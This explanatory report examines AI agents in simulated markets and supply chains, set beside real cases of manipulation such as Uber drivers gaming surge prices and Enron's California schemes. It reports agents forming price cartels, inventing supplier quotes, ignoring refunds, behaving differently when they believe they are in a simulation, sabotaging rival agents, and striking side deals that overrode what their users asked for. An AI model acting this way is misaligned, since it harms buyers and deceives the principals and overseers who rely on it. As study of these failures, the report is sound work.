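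Customers can still pay high prices after a cartel breaks down. After Sol cheated and Opus 5 followed, a bottle cost $2.14 instead of $2.15, still 43% more than the $1.50 the agents paid for it. If the cheapest machine wins every sale, sellers that ignored future profits would compete the price down to nearly $1.50. Whether prices fell further in the following weeks matters more to buyers than the number of broken truces.

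### Whether collusion paid

Opus 5 ended the Arena with about $7,000, behind Sol's total of about $7,400, according to TechFeed. Some press coverage makes Opus 5's dishonesty look more profitable by mistakenly using its score from the solo test, where it had no rivals to collude with or betray. TechRepublic gives that score, $11,182, as its average balance after a year of competition, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says it finished first with the same amount.

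Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on a later round of four games, in which none of the agents colluded.

| Round | Model | Arena balance | Solo balance | Agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor; broke 2 truces |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | $11,182 | In cartels or proposing them in all 6 games; broke 11 truces |
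| July | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | – | Broke 1 truce |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 | None |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 | None; rejected collusion about 30 times |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 | None |

All five models with both scores did worse in the Arena than alone, and Opus 5's score fell the most, by 37%. If its cartels had worked well, they should have protected it better from competition. The comparison is rough because the solo and Arena games differ in other ways, but it doesn't support the idea that collusion made Opus 5 rich.

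Sol's July win is better evidence that an agent can treat customers decently and still win. It paid $655 in refunds over the six games, compared with Opus 5's $8.54, and still finished ahead. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because it saw no clear penalty. Sol did not always behave well either, since it proposed a price floor and then broke it.

GPT-5.5 had a cleaner record. It finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in May, and in June it finished ahead of Fable 5 in five games without accepting any offers to collude. Andon's reviewers found that the competing prices it quoted to suppliers were real. However, it had joined some price cartels in an earlier round against Opus 4.7, which it also won.

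Fable 5 started every cartel in those five June games and came last. Its poor result doesn't prove that collusion is unprofitable, because Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in the solo test. Similarly, Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models and lost, but it also wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and spent over $9,000 on a "membership" in one run. Skill at buying probably affects the final balance more than anything the agents agree among themselves.

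High prices did not always come from a deal. Opus 4.8 charged far more for a Coke than its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning".

The September agents behaved badly even without forming a cartel. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid one distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the old one had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. These are deceptions rather than collusion, but a purchasing agent that invents quotes can get the same cost advantage that made Fable 5's wholesale plan possible. Preventing agents from fixing prices would not stop them from gaining power over supply by cheating.

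### How much weight the games can bear

Six games, or four, are very few for comparing models, so Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations, of other businesses, to try to get firmer figures for Fable 5. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose collusion, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

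The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is harder to attribute to luck. Opus 5 took part in cartels, or tried to, in all six of its games in July. Two months later, Opus 5.5 took part in none in its four games. The opponents had also changed, but Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Models did not improve steadily from one to the next, since Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors but Fable 5 was worse again. A company that checks one version of its agent for collusion should therefore check the next version too.

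As in most of the market experiments, the prompt made profit the goal. No version of the games included a firm ban on price coordination, so we can't tell how much of the conduct comes from the model and how much from the instruction. The market experiments had a competitive benchmark, but Andon didn't calculate one, so the harm to buyers is hard to measure.

Agents proposed or considered collusion even after noting that it could be illegal. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

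The most awkward limitation of these simulations is that agents can recognise them as simulations. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was in one. Several of its successors wrote about it openly. Fable 5 thought it could skip a refund because the customer was "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 wondered whether a rival would report it for collusion, decided that price coordination was "allowed in this sim", and went ahead. An agent that believes it is playing a game may bluff and betray in ways that it would avoid with real customers.

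The same awareness can also make agents behave better. On another occasion, Opus 4.8 turned down a deal because it was "probably against the rules". Andon's reviewers thought it usually refused out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. An agent that is honest only because it suspects a test may stop being honest once it decides nobody is watching, so it is unclear whether the games exaggerate or understate collusion.

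Lukas Petersson, the Andon co-founder, does not think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results. He told reporters that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can. His company sells its expertise in testing agents, so he benefits if the question seems urgent. His objection is still a good one, because agents in the Arena and purchasing agents in real warehouses both see product codes, stock levels and emails from strangers.

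## Simulated shortages: over-ordering, flooding and improvised contests

When a vending machine in the Arena stood empty, the most likely cause was bad planning by the agent running it. A purchasing manager who sees empty shelves may suspect collusion, such as suppliers agreeing to hold back goods. One way to test that suspicion is to simulate a supply chain in which nobody could gain from colluding and see whether shortages still happen.

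### The Beer Game

Business schools have used such a simulation, the Beer Game, since the 1960s. Four players each run one stage of a supply chain: retailer, wholesaler, distributor or factory. Each week, they decide only how much to order from the next stage up or, at the factory, how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players can't talk to each other, and a shipment takes about two weeks to arrive. Storing beer costs money, but running out costs more. In the version used by *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, a unit in stock costs 0.5 a week and a unit owed to a customer costs 1. Each stage has only one company and the players can't raise prices, so a cartel would serve no purpose.

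Small changes in what customers buy usually turn into large swings in orders at the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it can happen even if every company follows a sensible rule.

Suppose customers buy 100 battery packs a week from a shop and then start buying 110. Each company in the chain wants to have one week's worth of its customer's latest order, either in stock or on the way. When its customer orders 10 more packs, it orders 20 more, 10 to replace the extra packs it sold and 10 to raise its reserve. For simplicity, orders travel up the whole chain within the week.

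| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 6 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 2, the distributor orders 180 packs from a factory that has at most 100. The factory is at least 80 packs short, although customers want only 10 more than before. In week 3, the factory makes nothing. An investigator with only the factory's records would see unfilled orders and then no production, and might well conclude that the factory was withholding supply.

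Longer delays make the swings worse because each company has to keep more in reserve. If they all wanted two weeks' worth, the factory would try to make 910 packs in week 2. Players also tend to forget what they have already ordered. A shop that is 20 packs short orders 20 extra, sees the following week that it is still short, and orders another 20 while the first 20 are still on a truck.

### Agents in all four seats

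In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to LLM agents. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game. Customers bought 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Each game lasted 25 weeks, and the researchers ran each setup 30 times.

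Older models incurred about twice the students' costs. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower. These percentages don't quite match the costs in the same paper, since the first works out to an average of about 5,900 per student team and the second to about 6,900. Either way, the newer agents clearly had lower costs on average, but some of their runs went badly.

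| Agents | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than an average student team's run on either figure. The customers, prompts and rules were the same in every run, so the differences between runs came from the models' inconsistency. The retailer's orders hardly varied between runs, but the variation grew at each stage up the chain and as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip".

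They also ran games in which customers bought exactly 4 units every week, but orders at the upper stages still varied a lot from run to run. So if a company finds no outside cause for a shortage, such as a jump in demand or a factory fire, it can't conclude that somebody planned it.

Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. The model kept making the same mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and overlooking goods on the way. Capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand worked better, cutting costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper gives a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another, and reports that variation between runs fell from 26% to 12%. The cap stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order. A real company would find the cap harder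 to set because it doesn't know total demand in advance.

The biggest improvement came from training a single copy of Qwen-3 4B on simulated games, using the experience of all four stages, and then using it at every stage. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute this to the narrow objectives, but the most successful version of the joint training also scored each agent on its own costs, so pooling the experience in one model probably mattered more.

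Joint training is useful in a chain where everyone benefits from steadier orders, but it could be harmful among rivals. If two battery suppliers jointly trained a model to raise profits, it could learn to restrict output for both, much as an agent from a shared vendor would.

### One strong reasoner in a weak chain

The companies in a supply chain will rarely all use the same model. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) mixed weaker and stronger models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 units a week, and the agents knew this. The researchers ran 32 games of 20 weeks for each combination of models.

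When a single stronger model played wholesaler, distributor or factory, it lowered its own costs but raised the chain's total cost above that of four weaker models. Those stages receive only distorted orders from the stage below, and the stronger model apparently reacted more strongly to the distortions. It helped a little when it played retailer, where it had access to real customer demand.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as self-interested behaviour, which is unsurprising, since each agent's task was to minimise its own costs. The result still matters for judging a real shortage, because a company whose agent ends up better off than its partners may have made the shortage worse without planning to and without anyone's cooperation.

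When the agents could see stock and backlogs at the other stages, their orders became steadier in every combination. With GPT-5 at all four stages, the average variance of orders fell from about 31 to 14. Total cost was lowest when the agents had this information and every stage used a strong model.

Long and colleagues got a different result. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, but sharing stock figures helped little and often made the swings worse. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, and neither explains the disagreement. Sales figures are probably safer to share. If rival suppliers could see stock figures, members of a cartel could also use them to check on each other.

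Better reasoning in simple tasks doesn't guarantee steady ordering. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 avoided common human mistakes when stocking a single product for a single period, but still produced the bullwhip effect in the Beer Game.

### Taking too much from a shared supply

Agents can also cause a shortage by drawing on the same limited resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four simulated electricity users, each managed by an agent, had a solar-style surplus during the day and needed power at night. The agents shared an energy reserve that partly refilled itself each day, and did so fastest when it was moderately full. Each agent had instructions to keep its own power on. The agents could not communicate, trade or see what the others had taken.

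The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could replace what they needed. In the harshest setting, they needed 20% more than the most it could replace, and they requested an average of 21% more over the first 12 rounds, so they evidently cut back very little. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below its most productive level, which left the agents with less power later. This happened with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

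The researchers calculated that even a selfish user would have preserved the reserve if it valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents behaved as if they were much less patient. Agents this impatient would make poor cartel members in a market, because a cartel also depends on giving up something now for more later. All four would have been better off if they had agreed to take less, so this shortage came from a failure to cooperate.

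Anthropic saw a more extreme case when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This resembles shortage gaming, but a retailer who inflates an order risks being left with unwanted stock, while an agent that repeats a request for bandwidth loses almost nothing. One agent holding back wouldn't have helped much, since the others would have kept flooding the queue. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so it's unclear whether the flood of requests reduced the work done or just wasted effort.

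The example applies fairly directly to supply chains. If a distributor lets purchasing agents reserve stock for free and cancel later, a rumour of scarcity could lead them to make thousands of reservations within minutes. Agents built on the same model would probably react to the rumour in the same way.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents can also make the opposite mistake and all hold back at once. Idle capacity during a shortage is therefore also weak evidence of withholding, unless something shows that the agents left it idle to raise the price.

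### A contest over a codebase

Another Anthropic experiment shows what agents may do when only one of them can achieve its goal. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. At first, none of them had any information about the others.

The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs. Some conflicts ended when one agent forced the others out. Others ended in a truce, as 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 did.

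In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest. Each language's version would run the same tests, and the fastest would keep the codebase. Beforehand, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and had reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

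The contest was better than sabotage, and speed is a reasonable goal for a server, but the agents had no authority to make this deal. A user who asked for the software in Go would have got Rust because three agents had agreed on it, so from a principal's point of view the contest was a side deal. The agents should have stopped and asked, as they did in many of the other truces.

This experiment involved no goods, bids or payments, so it can't show that agents would run an auction, or what price one would reach. It does suggest that the choice of rules is worth watching. For example, two wholesalers' agents might both want a distributor's last container of drills. One proposes giving it to whoever can collect it first, without mentioning that its own warehouse is across the road. The rule sounds fair, so the other agent might accept it without realizing that it had already lost. The record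 would show an orderly contest that both sides had agreed to.

### Promises instead of payments

Agents may also trade scarce things for favours. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built small simulated worlds in which six agents ran on "energy". Each agent lost 3 units a day, plus a little for each call to its model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. Agents could create new energy only by solving cybersecurity tasks, and there were three of these a day. They could send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader, but nobody told them to trade.

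In one preliminary world without tasks, the agents talked and held elections but never gave each other energy. When agents had tasks to compete for, they made 86 transfers across 12 worlds, totaling about a seventh of the energy they produced. Many transfers kept a struggling agent going for another day, and some were loans that the borrower repaid.

In half of those worlds, the elected leader decided who got the tasks. In the other half, the leader had only a title and the system assigned tasks at random. Agents promised each other access to tasks ten times in the first group and never in the second. Three times, an agent voted for a candidate in return for a task and received the task. In one case, a candidate offered another agent a slot and first choice of task type in return for support, won the election, and gave all three slots to others. It later admitted breaking its promise.

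Zhang and Shang then simulated four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers almost disappeared, but the agents made 36 promises of access to tasks. They evidently still tried to control the work when their survival no longer depended on it.

A distributor's agent with too few drills to fill every order is in much the same position as the elected leader. It could favour a wholesaler whose agent promises to recommend renewing the distributor's contract. The price of the drills wouldn't change, so a check of prices and invoices would miss the deal. The comparison is limited because the researchers created both the scarcity and the elections, and three exchanges of votes for tasks are too few to estimate from how common such deals would be.

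### Has anyone seen agents auction a shortage they caused?

There appears to be no published experiment in which agents create a shortage and then auction the remaining stock. The closest is *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents competed for time on a single shared computer. The agents bid credits for a turn, could message each other privately, and then voted on the order of turns. The researchers set up both the shortage and the auction, but the agents added arrangements of their own.

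Some pairs agreed to alternate for the rest of a task, like members of a bidding ring who take turns winning. Others gave a partner a slot ahead of an outsider whose request was just as good. One agent kept an old promise somewhat to its own disadvantage, reasoning that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Lasting arrangements like these required agents that could remember earlier tasks, and they appeared mostly in newer models.

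The agents had instructions to treat bids as the main way to decide who went first, so these deals partly replaced the auction the designers intended. Not all the deals were harmful. One agent let a lower bidder go first because that bidder was close to its deadline. The main victims were the agents left out of the deals, whereas a bidding ring in a real auction takes money from the seller.

*BLAST* (2026) also has LLM agents trade in auctions, in this case for the right to use radio frequencies, but there too the designers wrote the auction rules.

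Agents have therefore caused shortages, set up contests and made side deals around an auction, but in separate experiments. An experiment that combined these would not be hard to build. A researcher could give one agent a warehouse, let several others buy from it, and allow them all to send messages and set their own terms of sale, but limit the seller to a fixed price in half the runs. If the seller held back more stock when it could call for bids, and stock was plentiful in both conditions, the auction would be the likely reason for the shortage.

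## Evidence from real markets

As of 4 December 2026, nobody had publicly documented AI agents colluding in a real supply chain. In *AI and collusion* (2026), Britain's competition authority, the CMA, writes only that agents "could, in theory" learn to coordinate. Its evidence on LLM agents comes from simulated markets, such as those of Fish and colleagues.

The closest thing to collusion between AI agents in the news was a discussion among agents that weren't trading anything. Prompers, Ford and colleagues, in *Agentic AI*, describe a thread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which agents argued for forming cartels. McCormick and White (2026), in *The robots are coming and inventing cartels*, leave open whether the posts were genuine, and quote a cybersecurity lecturer who called the site "a wonderful piece of performance art".

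The cases that have reached regulators and courts usually involve people suspected of coordinating through software. The CMA found in 2016 that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. American lawsuits generally allege that rivals used the same pricing program or gave confidential data to the same intermediary, according to PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*.

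The lack of a case is only weak evidence that agents don't collude, because few of them have had the chance. In France, services that let an agent handle a consumer's purchase were not yet on the market at the time of the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Tacit collusion is also hard to prove. Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities* notes that in 2019 Brazil's competition authority dropped a case about airlines' pricing algorithms because it lacked evidence of an explicit agreement. A company that caught its agent in a side deal would also have little reason to announce it.

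The field evidence comes from people who faced similar incentives, from pricing software simpler than AI agents, and from one small market where AI agents traded real goods.

### Drivers who switched off their apps

Uber and Lyft automatically add a surge charge to fares when too few drivers are available to meet demand. The charge is meant to attract more drivers and persuade some passengers to wait. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* describes how drivers at the airport, outside Washington, triggered surges themselves. Each evening, 120 to 150 drivers waited in a parking lot for the rush. Several times a night, they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, so the software registered no available drivers.

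*Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019) quotes a driver who said that the drivers knew when planes landed and logged off five minutes before. The surge then reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and they logged back on to collect it. The drivers said they did this because the companies paid them too little. They created an artificial shortage by explicit agreement, and passengers paid the higher fares.

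The trick works because a driver loses very little money by withholding supply. When battery supplier A held back 20 packs, it lost the profit on them, but a driver who logs off for two minutes can still sell the ride if he logs back on and accepts a passenger before the software detects that supply has recovered.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, used a game with two drivers and an average of between one and two customers to work out when it is profitable for drivers to log off. If both drivers stay online, they share the customers at the ordinary fare. If one logs off, the fare rises, but the other driver takes the first customer and the one who logged off gets only any remaining customers. If both log off, the fare rises to its maximum and they share the customers when they return.

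Suppose the ordinary fare is $20. The table applies the paper's formula to three situations and shows each driver's expected earnings.

| Average customers | Maximum surge | Both stay on | Only one logs off: that driver / the other | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10 | $15.00 | $11.67 / $23.33 | $22.50 |
| 1.5 | $20 | $15.00 | $13.33 / $26.67 | $30.00 |
| 1.8 | $20 | $18.00 | $23.11 / $28.89 | $36.00 |

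With 1.5 customers and a $10 surge, the drivers face the same incentives as cartel members. They do better if both log off, but each does better still by staying on while the other is off. With a $20 surge, neither wants to log back on once both are off, though neither wants to log off first. They need only trust each other, which is easier when drivers wait together in a parking lot.

With 1.8 customers and a $20 surge, each driver earns more by logging off whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. If both logged off at the same moment, each might have worked this out alone, though an observer would probably suspect a conspiracy. Logging off becomes less attractive if passengers give up when fares rise, because a driver who waits may then find no customers left.

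Schröder and colleagues also looked for the practice in price data. At Reagan National, fares spiked repeatedly in the late evening, when traffic was light, and the spikes had no apparent relation to the number of seats on arriving planes. They were all the same height because Uber had limited the surge after the press reports. The limit reduced what drivers could gain but evidently didn't stop the spikes.

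The researchers then compared fares on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. They separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from sudden ones caused by surge pricing. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai showed frequent, strong surges like those in Washington. The pattern is suggestive, but Schröder and colleagues could not see how many drivers were online and accept that it doesn't prove manipulation. Trains arriving in bunches at a station might produce similar surges. Uber told Youn and Theodorou that the behaviour was not widespread and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

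Software agents could exploit this kind of rule as drivers did. Suppose a wholesale marketplace automatically raises the price of drills when listed stock runs low. A distributor's agent could delist 500 drills for ten minutes, wait for the price to rise and relist them, and it could repeat this all day. If the marketplace had several large sellers, their agents might each learn that delisting is profitable, as in the case with 1.8 customers.

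The drivers' way of organising carries over less well to AI agents. The drivers could talk to each other, shared a grievance and could see who was still in the lot with the app on. Agents would need a message channel or a visible stock list to coordinate like this. Passengers with luggage at 11 p.m. also have few alternatives, whereas a shop that needs drills can usually wait an hour for the price to come down. An agent would therefore gain little from a ten-minute shortage unless its buyers were also in a hurry or bought automatically.

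### California, 2000 and 2001

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. The big utilities sold many of their gas-fired power stations to independent companies and bought power in daily auctions. Prices were mostly reasonable for two years, then rose sharply in the summer of 2000. By early 2001, the state had rolling blackouts and its largest utility was heading for bankruptcy.

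Withholding was unusually profitable in this market. Electricity was hard to store, and most households paid a fixed retail price, so they didn't use less when the wholesale price rose. Suppose a company can generate 2,000 megawatt-hours in an hour at a cost of $60 each, and the price is $100. It earns $80,000. If it withholds a tenth of its output and this pushes the price to $130, it sells 1,800 megawatt-hours at a margin of $70 and earns $126,000. A small cut could raise the price that much on a hot afternoon, when nearly every power station in the West was already running.

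Companies that also traded contracts could have a further reason to withhold supply, as supplier A did with its contract on the price of a battery pack. American prosecutors alleged that Reliant, a Texas energy company, shut down power stations on two days in June 2000 because its traders had bet on higher prices and were facing losses. Reliant had already agreed to pay $13.8 million to settle a regulator's case over the same two days.

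There was also outright collusion. In the week of the January 2001 blackouts, a trader at Enron, then one of the largest energy trading companies, phoned a power plant in Las Vegas and asked the staff to invent a reason to shut it down. They agreed to call it maintenance. Egan reported on a recording of the call in *Tapes Show Enron Arranged Plant Shutdown* (*New York Times*, 2005).

Traders also profited from differences in market rules between states. In late 2000, California's organised markets had a price cap of $250 a megawatt-hour, but prices outside the state were not capped. According to a December 2000 memo by Enron's lawyers, which the federal energy regulator later released, a trader could buy power in California for $250 on one day that month and sell it in the Pacific Northwest for $1,200. This was ordinary arbitrage, although it left California shorter of power.

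Another trade moved power out of the state and back in. Enron's traders called it Ricochet, and others called it megawatt laundering. When California's grid operator ran short, it sometimes paid more than the cap for imports. Suppose a trader buys 100 megawatt-hours in California a day ahead at $250 each, for $25,000. The trader sends the power to a company in another state, which charges $5 a megawatt-hour, or $500, to take it and send it back. The next day, the grid operator is 100 megawatt-hours short and buys the trader's power as an import at $400 a megawatt-hour, for $40,000, which leaves the trader with a profit of $14,500.

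No power station produced any extra power. The arbitrage was manipulative because the trader had helped cause the grid operator's shortage by taking power out of the previous day's market, and the operator then paid $15,000 more to get the same power back. The trade also needed a partner across the border, although the partner might have known only that it was earning a small fee.

### How much of the price rise was scarcity

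In 2000, dry weather reduced hydroelectric power from the Northwest, California's demand for electricity was growing, and natural gas and pollution permits became much more expensive. These conditions would have raised electricity prices even if no generator had withheld supply, so economists had to estimate what prices would have been if every generator had sold whenever the price covered its costs.

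In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) studied why spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59% of the rise, about $4.1 billion, to market power, the ability of sellers to push the price above the competitive level. Higher production costs accounted for 21%. The other 20% was the extra profit that cheap power stations earn in any competitive market when an expensive one sets the price. To estimate the competitive price for each hour, they ranked the power stations by cost, including fuel and permits, allowed for random breakdowns, and took the cost of the last station needed to meet demand.

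Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market During Summer 2000*, also found a large gap between actual and competitive prices. In hours with high prices, they found that generators had not used capacity that would have been profitable to run at the going price, which is direct evidence of withholding.

Harvey and Hogan (2001), in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding in California*, disputed this kind of evidence. A gas-fired power station may take hours to start, so an idle one can't always profit from a single high-priced hour. It may also have to stay in reserve or save its permitted emissions for later. A model that ignores these limits will underestimate the competitive price and classify ordinary operating decisions as withholding. When supply is tight, a small error in available capacity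 can also greatly change the estimated price.

These objections make the 59% uncertain, but they probably don't account for the whole gap, since the market had the same kinds of power station in quieter months, when prices stayed close to the competitive estimate. The federal regulator's staff report, *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), found extensive manipulation but still named supply shortfalls and bad market design as the root causes. The two explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. A generator gains little from withholding when others have plenty of spare capacity, so the real shortage made withholding profitable.

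Most of the withholding may not have needed collusion. *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* (Puller, 2007) found that the generators behaved roughly like companies in a Cournot market, each restricting output for its own benefit. Prices were well below what a cartel would have charged.

AI agents can also withhold supply in this way without a partner, and they can search for loopholes. A trading agent could compare thousands of routes, contracts and regional price rules, and might send drills out of a price-capped region and back without anyone suggesting it. Most of the prompts in the experiments gave agents the goal of maximising profit. Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's western trading desk, told the court when he pleaded guilty that he had been trying to do the same for the company.

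Prices of most goods wouldn't rise as much. Wholesalers keep drills in stock, for example, shops can switch brands, and customers put off buying when the price triples. A part with one approved maker and no substitute is more like electricity on a hot afternoon. A company's AI agents also might not leave the same evidence. Enron's traders named their schemes and discussed them on recorded telephone lines, but an agent that learned the same schemes by trial and error might leave only shipment records.

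### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

The drivers and the energy traders made their decisions themselves. The best-known evidence on algorithms setting prices in a real market comes from a study of German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). The CMA cites it as one of only a few such studies.

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, but they don't report how they choose their prices. Software that learns from past sales and rivals' prices became widely available there in 2017. Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it by looking for sudden, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Many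 of the shifts came in mid-2017, which fits the software's arrival.

In the paper's 2020 version, adopting pricing software raised a petrol station's average profit margin by about 9%, but stations with no competitor in their postcode area gained nothing. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. For a station that normally makes 8 cents a litre, that is an increase of a little over 2 cents, which few motorists would notice.

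Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, which makes the evidence that the software weakened competition much stronger. If the software had only forecast demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. The increase began about a year after both competing stations had adopted the software, which Assad and colleagues take as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other.

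The main difficulty is that stations chose whether to adopt the software. If a new housing estate brings more customers to two neighbouring stations, their margins rise and they can also afford new software. In a simple comparison, the effect of the housing estate would look like an effect of the software. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used decisions made at each brand's headquarters. When a brand introduces the software at most of its stations, a given station is more likely to get it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. They used only this part of the variation in adoption to estimate the effect.

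That works only if the brand changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time. A brand that bought pricing software in 2017 might also have told its managers to stop matching every rival's discount. Data from the stations without competitors can't rule this out, since those stations had no rival to match. The method of identifying adopters could also miss some stations and wrongly include others, although such mistakes, if random, would normally make the estimated effect too small.

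Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how the algorithms kept prices up. They may have learned to retaliate against price cuts, as patient sellers do in theory. But two neighbouring stations may also have bought the same vendor's program, and nobody outside the companies could see how it used the stations' data.

The CMA also cites Musolff's research on pricing software used by online sellers. Musolff found that after programs had undercut one another to a low price, some raised their prices at regular intervals to draw rivals' prices back up. The software did not have to learn this strategy because it was part of its rules.

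The German result is the closest real counterpart to the experiments in which agents could not talk. It suggests that ordinary companies, with managers who could have intervened, may end up with higher margins when their software competes with a rival's. The effect required both sides to adopt the software, which also matches the experiments in which prices fell when one agent ignored the future or couldn't see its rival.

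But these were not LLM agents, and they could see every competitor's price in a public database, unlike sellers who negotiate supply contracts in private. Petrol stations also rarely hold back fuel to make it scarce, so the study is evidence about prices, not withheld supply.

### Agents trading their principals' belongings

Anthropic's own report, *Project Deal* (2026), describes the office market in which Claude agents closed 186 deals for 69 employees. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without asking the employees to approve any deal. One agent bought its employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

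Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged goods in only one version, where all the agents ran on Opus, and they didn't know which version it was until afterwards.

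For items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Opus users also closed about two more deals each.

On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the employees rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three.

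However, nobody lost money or received worse goods because they had a Haiku agent, since the exchange used the results of a market with only Opus agents. People were judging lists of imaginary purchases and sales, and might have looked more closely at a real payment. They were also Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and every deal was with a colleague.

The experiment also provides little evidence about collusion. Anthropic reports no collusion, but it didn't set the market up to be especially competitive. The agents sold odd items such as a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, so they had few rivals to agree a price with. The market lasted a week, which gave a cartel little time to form, and the people instructing the agents often cared about being pleasant.

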